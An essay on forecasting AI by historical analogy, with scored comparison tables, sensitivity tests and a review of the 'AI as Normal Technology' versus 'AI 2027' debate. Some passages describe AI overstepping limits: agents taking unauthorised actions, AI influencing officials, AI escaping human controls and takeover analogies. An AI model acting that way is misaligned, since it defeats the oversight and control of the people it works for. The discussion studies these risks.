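The raters then try the codebook on a few other outside technologies. This pilot shows which rules are unclear while there is still time to change them. If the weighted alpha for an attribute is below 0.667, the coordinator reads the raters' reasons, rewrites the rule and runs another pilot. The new pilot uses different technologies because reusing the old ones would partly test whether the raters remember the discussion.

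In the main round, each rater works alone. Fox-Glassman and Weber had participants rate all 30 items on one characteristic before moving on to the next, and varied the order of the items. Both practices suit this task. Scoring all the technologies on one attribute at a time makes the rater compare them by the same rule, and a general liking for AI is less likely to affect all its scores.

For each score, raters record their best value, the lowest and highest values they could defend, the main evidence and a one-sentence explanation. Raters can't be rewarded for accuracy, because there is no official answer. LEAP had the same problem with the Richter question, which it left unresolved as "inherently subjective". It instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. It also excluded participants who both rushed and wrote almost nothing.

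The coordinator calculates agreement from these first, independent scores, before any discussion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Seeing the summary can correct mistakes, but people also move towards the majority because it is the majority. Keeping both the first and the revised scores lets a reader see how much the experts agreed before they saw each other's answers.

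The coordinator should report any remaining disagreement as a distribution. If five raters give AI a 1 for autonomy and five give it a 4, the average of 2.5 describes a system none of them had in mind. The coordinator should also keep each rater's six scores for AI together. Otherwise someone could mix scores from different raters and recreate the composite error.

### Language models as raters

Language models could be used instead of experts to score hundreds of technologies in an afternoon, but the evidence that they judge as people do is weak, at least on one related task. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compared ratings of how relevant 280 papers were to a review. Two people reached a kappa of 0.31, which is only fair agreement. One of them reached −0.008 with ChatGPT, and the other reached 0.172 with Claude.

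The models' ratings also varied less, with standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.76 and 0.69 for the people. In a technology table, raters who avoid the ends of the scale would shrink the distances between all the technologies. Relevance is partly a matter of taste, so models might do better with a codebook about costs and deaths, but someone would have to test that.

High agreement among models would be hard to interpret. Their developers train them on much of the same text, including the many articles that compare AI with nuclear weapons or electricity. Several models may therefore give the same score because they learned the same comparison. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth only

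k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent raters. Ten models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Human experts read the same famous papers too, but with a correlation of 0.2, ten of them would be worth 3.6. Both correlations are illustrative. Running one model ten times measures its consistency and adds no new raters.

Models are more useful for testing the codebook. If a model's score changes when someone rewords a rule without altering its meaning, the rule is worth reviewing before people use it. The coordinator can also replace a technology's name with a plain description of its costs, uses and effects, a test that works on people as well as models. A model that gives "nuclear technology" a 4 for capital intensity but the unnamed description a 2 is probably relying on the technology's reputation.

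## Testing how AI's nearest historical neighbours change with the scores

Disagreement among raters matters to a forecaster only if it changes the forecast. The table collects the scores from the sections on individual attributes, and its last two columns give each older technology's distance from AI. These scores are illustrative, since no panel of independent raters has checked them.

| Technology | Generality | Diffusion speed | Dual use | Autonomy | Capital intensity | Destructive ceiling | Distance from AI, low scoring | Distance from AI, high scoring |
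|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Internet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Nuclear technology | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Biotechnology | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Cryptography | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Industrial chemistry | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| AI, low scoring | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
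| AI, high scoring | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | – |

In the low scoring, the internet is clearly AI's nearest neighbour, and nuclear technology is six times as far away. In the high scoring, the internet and biotechnology tie for nearest, but neither is close, at a distance of 10. AI has the same scores for generality and dual use in both versions, so the other four attributes account for the whole change.

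### Raising one score at a time

The simplest test starts from the low scoring and raises one of those four scores to 4.

| AI's scores | Electricity | Internet | Nuclear | Biotechnology | Cryptography | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scoring | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Diffusion speed raised to 4 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Autonomy raised to 4 | 7 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Capital intensity raised to 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
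| Destructive ceiling raised to 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

Only raising AI's destructive ceiling score makes a different technology its sole nearest neighbour. The increase brings biotechnology 3 points closer and moves the internet 3 points away, leaving biotechnology at a distance of 3 and the internet and chemistry at 5. At an intermediate score of 2, chemistry ties with the internet, and at 3 all three technologies tie.

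Raising AI's autonomy score leaves the order of its neighbours unchanged, although its distance from the internet grows from 2 points to 5. Raising its capital intensity score makes electricity as close to AI as the internet is, because power stations are also expensive.

### Changing several scores together

One-at-a-time tests are popular because any change in the result must come from the one score that was changed. But *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows that with ten uncertain inputs, changing one at a time leaves over 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs, which a one-at-a-time test would never find.

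Changing one score at a time is an adequate test if the model is linear. It also works for AI's distance from any single technology, because each attribute adds its own difference regardless of the others. But picking the smallest of six distances is not linear, so changing several scores together can produce a nearest neighbour that no single change produces.

AI's low-to-high ranges allow three scores for diffusion speed, three for capital intensity, four for autonomy and four for destructive ceiling. That makes 144 combinations, which is few enough to check every one easily. Changing one score at a time, starting from the low scoring, covers 11 of them.

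| Technology | Sole nearest neighbour | Tied for nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 76 | 56 |
| Biotechnology | 12 | 36 |
| Electricity | 0 | 24 |
| Industrial chemistry | 0 | 24 |
| Nuclear technology | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptography | 0 | 0 |

Biotechnology is AI's sole nearest neighbour only when AI scores 4 for destructive ceiling and 2 for diffusion speed. If AI could be catastrophic but also spreads quickly, the internet is at least as good a match. So someone who compares AI with biotechnology because of AI's dangers should also have a view on how fast AI spreads.

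These counts aren't probabilities, because some combinations are much more plausible than others. A few might describe no actual system, and the rater should discard those to avoid the composite error. Still, nuclear technology is never AI's nearest neighbour, despite being a favourite analogy. Even when AI scores 4 for both capital intensity and destructive ceiling, nuclear technology's narrow range of uses and slow spread keep it behind biotechnology.

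The older technologies' scores are open to dispute too. If a rater gives nuclear technology a 4 for dual use, as Vaynman and Volpe's coding would suggest, it joins the three-way tie at 10 in the high scoring. If she gives biotechnology a 3 for generality, it leads alone at 9.

### How attribute weights choose the winner

So far, every attribute has counted equally. Multiplying an attribute's differences by 2 makes it count double. In the low scoring, the internet remains AI's nearest neighbour whichever attribute is doubled, but in the high scoring, the nearest neighbour changes depending on which one is doubled.

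| Attribute with double weight, high scoring | Nearest neighbour | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Internet | 10 |
| Diffusion speed | Internet | 11 |
| Dual use | Internet and biotechnology | 10 |
| Autonomy | Biotechnology | 13 |
| Capital intensity | Internet and nuclear technology | 12 |
| Destructive ceiling | Biotechnology | 10 |

With a double weight on destructive ceiling, nuclear technology is AI's second-nearest neighbour, at 12. If capital intensity also counts double, nuclear technology becomes the nearest at 12, with biotechnology at 13. The nuclear analogy therefore depends on both a high estimate of AI's cost and danger and a reason to give them more weight than AI's range of uses. There may be a good reason to do so when asking whether governments could control AI, but that weighting would be hard to defend for a question about productivity.

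A forecaster who sees the distances before choosing the attribute weights can pick weights that produce the neighbour she wanted, so it is better to choose the weights first. *Contribution of Case Based Reasoning in the Exploitation of Return of Experience* (2012) describes a tool for studying railway accidents that lets the user set the weight of each attribute before it searches for similar accidents.

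The distance formula can also weight some attributes more heavily without anyone noticing. King and Zeng's *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* uses a similar distance but divides each difference by that attribute's range in the data. The older technologies' scores range from 0 to 1 for autonomy but from 0 to 4 for capital intensity. With King and Zeng's formula, one point of autonomy would therefore count as much as four points of capital intensity, and biotechnology would be slightly closer to AI than the internet is in the high scoring.

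Such choices can lead to what *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class of past cases. The paper quotes Robin Hanson's view that people should prefer categories and similarity maps that a substantial intellectual community has found useful. The six attributes here haven't passed that test, but they at least let the two sides find out which score or weight they disagree about.

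### When no precedent is close

A nearest neighbour always exists, even if nothing resembles the new case. King and Zeng suggest a rule of thumb that a past case is near enough to be useful if it is no farther away than roughly the average distance between pairs of past cases. The six older technologies form 15 pairs, with an average distance of 7.5. Every technology except nuclear is closer to AI than that in the low scoring, but none is in the high scoring.

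Distance matters because it lets different methods disagree. Suppose two formulas fit the past cases equally well, and the prediction of each can change by at most L for every point of distance. At a distance of d, their predictions can differ by as much as

2 × L × d

so the possible disagreement at 10 points is five times as large as at 2. King and Zeng prove a more general version of this result. The past cases can't show which formula is right, because both fit them.

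They illustrate the problem with questions about democracy. Their data included autocracies similar to Poland in 1990, so history offered some guide to what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy again. The data included no autocracies similar to Canada in 1996. A statistical model would still have produced an estimate for Canada, but it would have been based mostly on the model's assumptions.

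They also propose a stricter test, which is whether some weighted average of the past cases' scores matches the new case's scores. AI fails this test even under the low scoring. But six cases cover so little of a six-attribute space that almost any new technology would fail too, so the average-distance rule is more informative here.

The warning that AI has no good precedent under the high scoring depends heavily on autonomy. Without that attribute, AI is 6 points from the internet and 7 from biotechnology, while the average distance between older technologies falls to 7.1. A forecaster who regards autonomy as a setting that people choose could therefore still use both precedents, but one who thinks autonomy changes who is acting should treat AI under the high scoring as having no good precedent.

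### Turning distances into base rates

The nearest neighbour alone gives a base rate of either 0 or 1. Using all six cases and giving the closer ones more weight avoids this. With weights of one over distance, the formula is

base rate = sum of 1/distance for cases with the outcome / sum of 1/distance for all cases

For example, suppose the outcome is that a treaty bans or limits the technology's weapons. It has occurred for nuclear technology, biotechnology and chemistry. In the low scoring, the base rate is

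(1/12 + 1/6 + 1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 0.50/1.42 = 35%

A second outcome is that the technology has killed over 100,000 people as a weapon. In the table, nuclear technology and chemistry have this outcome.

| AI's scores | Treaty, nearest neighbour only | Treaty, all six cases | Over 100,000 deaths, all six cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scoring | 0% | 35% | 24% |
| Low scoring with ceiling raised to 4 | 100% | 59% | 28% |
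| High scoring | 0% or 100% (tie) | 52% | 33% |

If the six cases were weighted equally, the rates would be 50% for the treaty and 33% for the deaths. The high scoring gives almost the same rates because it places AI so far from all six cases that they count nearly equally. Its 52% for the treaty therefore contains hardly any information about AI.

This kind of average has a theoretical justification. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) show that someone who forms beliefs from past cases must average those cases, weighted by similarity, if combining two sets of cases always gives her a belief somewhere between the beliefs that each set would give alone. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) propose defining probability as such an average. Their example is a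 patient whose doctor has no records of identical patients but many of similar ones.

Some practical evidence also supports using more than one or two analogies. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* that a reference class worked better for private-equity decisions than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. But according to McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo and Camerer's research on films compared each new film with 40 others, which is a much stronger basis for a forecast than six technologies.

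The choice of formula matters as well. Weights of one over distance are simple, but they break down if AI matches a past case exactly, since the distance is then 0. Gilboa and colleagues use weights that shrink exponentially with distance:

weight = e^(−distance)

Applying this to the distances here gives treaty rates of 12% in the low scoring, 88% with the ceiling raised and 53% in the high scoring. The first two are far from the 35% and 59% in the table, although the scores are identical. With exponential weights, the nearest neighbour again largely determines the rate.

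### Predicting the past cases

Gilboa and colleagues recommend choosing the attribute weights that best predict each past case from the others. The same check can show whether the equal-weight formula has any predictive value. The forecaster leaves out each older technology in turn and calculates its treaty rate from the other five, weighting each by one over its distance from the technology left out.

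| Technology | Predicted chance of a treaty | Treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 47% | No |
| Internet | 52% | No |
| Cryptography | 56% | No |
| Nuclear technology | 48% | Yes |
| Biotechnology | 43% | Yes |
| Industrial chemistry | 33% | Yes |

These predictions are poor. The predicted chance of a treaty was higher, on average, for technologies without one than for those with one. The mean squared error is 0.31, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. This is partly due to the test itself, because leaving out a technology that has a treaty leaves only two others that do. Similarity still helps a little, since ignoring it and using the plain rate among the other five technologies gives an error of 0.36.

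Better attribute weights might improve the result, but there are too few cases to estimate them. With six weights to adjust and six outcomes to match, a good fit could easily be luck. The percentages above therefore show how sensitive the method is, but they aren't reliable enough to use as forecasts.

### Disputed outcomes

The treaty outcome is clearest for chemistry. According to the United Nations disarmament office's page *Chemical Weapons*, 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in July 2023 inspectors confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed. Biological weapons are also banned, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. If the question were only about bans and the rater changed nuclear technology to "No", the rates for the three scorings would be 29%, 49% and 36%.

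The "No" answers for electricity and cryptography are also doubtful. Neither has obvious weapons to ban, so "not applicable" may be more accurate. Leaving both out raises the rates to 50%, 76% and 73%. The internet can stay in because states have discussed banning cyber weapons.

Deaths look easier to count. For nuclear weapons the answer is secure, because even the low estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga reproduces total 150,000 deaths.

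Chemistry is close to the threshold. *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, puts deaths from gas in the First World War at over 90,000. UNODA and the OPCW (2015), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, both put them at nearly 100,000. *Genesis and Historical Development*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, puts them at more than 100,000. Counting the gas chambers of the Holocaust would raise the total far above the threshold, but a rater might not class them as weapons.

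If chemistry changes to "No", the rates for over 100,000 deaths fall from 24%, 28% and 33% to 6%, 10% and 16%. Under the low scoring of AI, a dispute about at most 10,000 deaths a century ago changes the rate by 18 percentage points, twice as much as switching to the high scoring does. Biotechnology could change to "Yes", because some estimates of the deaths from Japan's plague attacks exceed 100,000. If biotechnology and chemistry both count as "Yes", the rates rise to 35%, 59% and 52%.

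The outcomes aren't independent either. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered both chemical and biological weapons, so their treaties share a history. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that anyone can define an objective probability when past cases influence each other or the new one. Their example is wars in the Middle East, where each war changes the chance of the next. Treaties are similar, because diplomats who negotiate over AI will know what happened with nuclear and chemical weapons.

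### Using a diffusion score to predict diffusion

Forecasters also use neighbours to estimate how long AI will take to spread. Someone who expects deep use in organisations to take more than 30 years would lower AI's diffusion score from 2 to 1. Electricity's distance from AI then falls from 4 points to 3, and the internet's rises from 2 to 3, so they tie.

The two precedents lead to very different timelines. In Fink and colleagues' data, electricity took an average of 49 years to reach a country and the internet took 6, a figure Comin and Mestieri also give. Averaging only these two lags, weighted by one over distance, gives the following results.

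| AI's diffusion score | Distance from electricity | Distance from the internet | Weighted average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 27.5 years |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 years |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 17 years |
| Left out | 3 | 1 | 17 years |

The forecaster who chose the 1 now has a longer timeline, but her historical reason for it is circular. She assumed that AI would spread slowly, which made it more like electricity, and then concluded from electricity that AI would spread slowly. The historical lags are real, but her assumption determined how much weight electricity's lag received.

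Gilboa and colleagues keep the characteristics that determine similarity separate from the outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster predicting diffusion should leave out the diffusion score when measuring similarity. Measured early adoption could still be legitimate evidence about later adoption, but she should use it directly and say so.

A weighted average of past cases also can't fall outside the observed range, so the lag here will be between 6 and 49 years however AI is scored. Fink and colleagues found that average lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. A forecaster who thinks this trend will continue has to adjust for it separately, because the formula doesn't account for trends.

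### The same fault in forecasts of catastrophe

Suppose a rater gives AI a 4 for destructive ceiling because she expects a catastrophe. The score moves AI closer to nuclear technology and biotechnology. If she then cites their history as evidence that AI is dangerous, her argument is circular. Basing a high score on separate evidence reduces this problem, but the score still measures how bad the outcome could be, which is part of what she wants to predict.

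The scores for older technologies can also contain the outcome. Chemistry scored 2 for destructive ceiling because of the number of people gas killed in the First World War, and the same deaths decide whether it met the 100,000 threshold. Leaving out destructive ceiling changes the rate for that outcome from 24% to 25% in the low scoring and from 33% to 29% in the high scoring. The gap between the scorings falls from 9 percentage points to 4, so about half of it came from an attribute that overlaps with the outcome.

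A similar overlap affects the treaty question, but it matters less. The dual-use scores for nuclear technology and chemistry reflect what inspectors can distinguish, which people learned partly by carrying out treaties. Leaving out dual use raises the treaty rate from 35% to 40% in the low scoring and from 52% to 54% in the high scoring.

### A checklist for forecasters

1. Before calculating anything, write down the question, the outcome for each past case and the attribute weights. Remove any attribute that measures the outcome.
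2. Change one of AI's scores at a time across its defensible range, including the alternatives that other raters gave. Do the same for disputed scores of older technologies.
3. Change pairs of scores, or every combination if there are few enough. Discard combinations that no single system could have.
4. Drop each attribute in turn. In the low scoring, the internet leads every time. In the high scoring, biotechnology leads in three of the six tests and the internet in two, while dropping dual use produces a three-way tie with nuclear technology.
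5. Drop each past case in turn. For the treaty question, this gives rates from 21% to 55% in the low scoring, from 41% to 72% with the ceiling raised, and from 40% to 65% in the high scoring.
6. Compare AI's smallest distance with the average distance between past cases. If it is larger, say that no precedent is close.
7. Report the whole range, together with the score, weight or case that moved the result most. For the treaty question, the range in step 5 is 21% to 72%, and anyone who quotes only one figure from it should explain why the others are wrong.

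## How "normal technology" and "transformative AI" score the same attributes

The low and high scorings resemble two positions in the public debate over AI. In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The same month, a group including the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. The two groups have since debated each other, and in November 2025 they wrote down what they agree on.

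### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades

"Normal" doesn't mean minor here, since Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet normal too. They divide a technology's progress into four stages:

- **Invention**: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation**: companies turn the methods into products, such as an AI code editor.
- **Adoption**: a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
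- **Diffusion**: use spreads through society, which may require changes to firms, social norms and laws.

Faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. As an invented example, suppose a hospital waits 2 years for a good enough model and 5 more for a product built on it, then takes 20 to reorganise its work. Eliminating the first stage shortens the total from 27 years to 25. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI methods improve.

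"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the limits are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors having spotted the problem first. Safety also slowed self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but cars needed more than two decades of a similar learning process because they couldn't safely make millions of mistakes on real roads.

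Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power, because people decide what a system may access and do. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on access to having a person approve every action, which they think would either become a formality or lose a company business to less careful competitors. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

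"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the market rewards companies that keep their AI under control. Waymo, a self-driving company known for caution, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which sold its self-driving unit. A system that took orders too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is the paper's main reason for doubting catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent.

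The essay presents its scenario as the median outcome, gives no probabilities and leaves out military AI. Bhide (2024) made a similar comparison a year earlier, calling AI more like telephony or vaccines than nuclear weapons.

### Why the *AI 2027* authors think the limits will give way

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within 2 to 10 years. They argue that the slow stages matter least inside AI companies, which face little regulation and quickly adopt their own latest models. Once those models are far more capable than people, companies could use them to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

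They also argue that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but a survey they cite found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to set anything up. The survey is good evidence of rapid first use, but weaker evidence about whether hospitals will let AI make decisions, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

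Their answer on self-driving cars is more damaging. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the long delay came from the software's need for data, and they see no reason future AI should always need more data than a person. If they are right, the speed limit is partly a property of current AI, and forecasters shouldn't assume it will last.

The two sides also disagree about whether human performance is near the maximum possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that someone in 1980 would have thought nobody could forecast better than professional pundits, but superforecasters later did.

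In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it harder to believe that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, though it doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that people often give to charity voluntarily.

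### How much faster would research go?

Whether AI can speed up its own development depends heavily on how much of the work it takes over. If AI does a fraction f of the research s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if AI did its share instantly, automating 70% of the work would make research only 3.3 times as fast, and automating 95% would make it 20 times as fast. Only full automation removes the limit on speed, so someone can expect little dramatic change from partial automation and explosive progress from full automation.

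Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to rate the work. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast, but Claude's share has risen steeply. Claude may also lead work without doing it well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

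### What the two sides agree on

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which people from both groups signed, defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

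The two sides mainly disagree about whether strong AGI is coming soon. *AI 2027* says it will more likely than not arrive within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can produce it in a laboratory by making models bigger, because it would need to learn from the real world over a long time. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade anyway. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

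The signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and they expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris. High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence for either side. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, and 99.9% with extra features that OpenAI designed. Both sides had said that AI might soon master that benchmark.

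One of their shared expectations, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks too cautious. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unpublished model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI warns that some of the unchecked results could contain errors, and mathematics is easier to verify than most sciences, but the release came more than two years before early 2029.

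The argument has continued in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. In May, Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, suggests that the "normal technology" essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether it is right.

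A better criticism comes from the forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, which says Narayanan described in an interview a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such an AI would have to think much as people do, so "normal" seems the wrong word. The example also weakens the claim that people stay in control. An executive who follows the AI's advice on everything keeps her formal authority, but she may have become the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

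### The six scores side by side

Neither side has used the 0 to 4 scale, so the scores below are translated from their statements. The second column covers the AI that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee. The third covers strong AGI, except for the diffusion score, which is based on AI adoption so far.

| Attribute | Normal technology | *AI 2027* authors | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 4: a general-purpose technology like electricity | 4: so general that people easily fit it into their work | Nothing |
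| Diffusion speed | 1–2: diffusion takes "decades, not years" | 4: apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever | The facts so far |
| Dual use | 4: whether a capability is harmful depends on context | 4: the armed forces buy from companies that also serve the public | Nothing |
| Autonomy | 3: a tool that people monitor without approving every step | 4: operates by itself and coordinates with other systems | Which AI to score |
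| Capital intensity | 2: costs are falling, and states can easily afford them | 4: AI companies, government and the military matter most | Which actor to score |
| Destructive ceiling | 1: catastrophic misalignment is "speculative" | 4: future AI could defeat human controls | Which AI to score |

The scores for capital intensity are the least certain because neither side addresses it directly. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss who could obtain a capable model, and *AI 2027* discusses who will build the first extremely capable one.

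On diffusion, both sides accept the survey finding that many Americans use generative AI, but only for a small share of their work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the hours matter. The AI Futures Project replies that brief use can be important, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and one chatbot session could have produced a country's tariff rates. The general point is right, but the tariff example is unproven, and the US government denies using AI to set the rates. A few important decisions also don't show that most organisations have changed how they work.

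The normal-technology scores differ from the worked table's low scoring mainly on autonomy, which gets a 3 instead of a 1 because Narayanan and Kapoor expect capable agents under supervision, while the low scoring describes a chatbot. Their diffusion score could also be 1 instead of 2. With a 2, AI is 4 points from the internet and 6 from electricity. With a 1, it is 5 points from each, and no other technology is as close. The scores therefore support their favourite precedents, although the diffusion score is partly based on the history of electricity.

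*AI 2027* matches the high scoring exactly, and no past technology comes close to it, but those scores describe a system that doesn't exist yet. The *AI 2027* team agreed in *Asterisk* that AI before strong AGI will mostly work as a tool and spread fairly gradually. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their view to everything people call AI. If the two sides scored only today's coding agents, they would probably differ much less on autonomy and destructive ceiling.

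### Does slow adoption keep harm manageable?

The reassuring argument is that AI, like electricity and the internet, will take decades to spread, so people will have time to deal with its harms. The comparison is reasonable for productivity, which rises only when many organisations change. It is less convincing for catastrophe, because a single organisation can cause one. One company could give its most capable system far too much access even while average adoption is slow.

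Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI risk has "no useful reference class", and they base their view of catastrophe on their argument about control, not on the record of electricity. A forecaster who cites them for a low base rate of disaster has therefore misread them.

On accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. A badly run reactor mainly harms the country that built it, so that country's government has good reason to regulate reactors. The comparison works when the harm stays local, as with a faulty hospital system, but an agent that breaks into computers can harm people in other countries within minutes. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions. These incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the warnings came long before any catastrophe, but they also show that developers can give agents too much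 access by mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when research might show that it is zero. For example, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the probability. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project concedes that AI risk is harder to forecast but sees the difference as one of degree.

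The AI Futures Project also recalls the early debate about COVID-19. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the rising case numbers, with "base-raters", who noted that the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project admits that it picked a case in which the alarm was justified, so the example can't show how often such alarms are. But it does show that a base rate becomes unreliable when measurements of the new case already differ sharply from the usual pattern.

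The two views also lead to conflicting policies. Spreading AI widely, including through open models, helps if the main danger is that a few companies or governments gain too much power, but keeping the most capable models in few hands may help if it is an AI system that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that governments can simply compromise, though they think measures such as early warning systems would help in either case.

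### Economic growth transitions as the reference class

Some people who find no close precedent among technologies look instead at past changes in economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divided human history into hunting, farming and industry. World output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up about 280-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. If a third transition sped it up by a similar factor, output would double every three weeks to three months.

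Hanson also found that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period before the next one began. Output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820. If "a few hundred" means 200 to 400, one or two doublings remain. At 15 years per doubling, the next transition would come between about 2041 and 2056. Output has grown only about fortyfold since 1900, so counting from then would delay both dates by about 20 years.

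The dates are therefore very sensitive to when industry "began". The class also contains only two transitions, and estimates of output before modern times are rough. Most importantly, the record contains no evidence that AI will cause the third transition. To conclude that it will, a forecaster needs separate evidence that AI can replace people in most work, including research. Hanson's pattern is useful mainly against the claim that growth can never speed up dramatically, because growth has done so twice.

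### AI as a more capable species

The other option is to compare AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), because gorillas' survival now depends on what people do. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread through Europe, and people hunted New Zealand's giant moa birds to extinction within about two centuries of settling there.

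The three attributes that can sensibly apply to a species are generality, autonomy and destructive ceiling, and people score 4 on each. In the high scoring, AI also scores 4 on each, while biotechnology, the closest of the six technologies, is 5 points away. In the low scoring, AI is 6 points from people and only 1 point from the internet. So comparing AI to a species works well for someone who has already given AI the highest scores, but the comparison is not an independent reason to give them.

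Prospect summarises the opposing view as saying that earlier innovations didn't create a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence can't be measured on one scale across species, and that people owe their power more to technology than to their brains. The AI Futures Project replies that Mozart was plainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if it is hard to compare him with Einstein. Narayanan and Kapoor's points are both fair, but the one about technology doesn't show that AI is safe. When human societies with similar brains but very different technology have met, the weaker side has often fared terribly.

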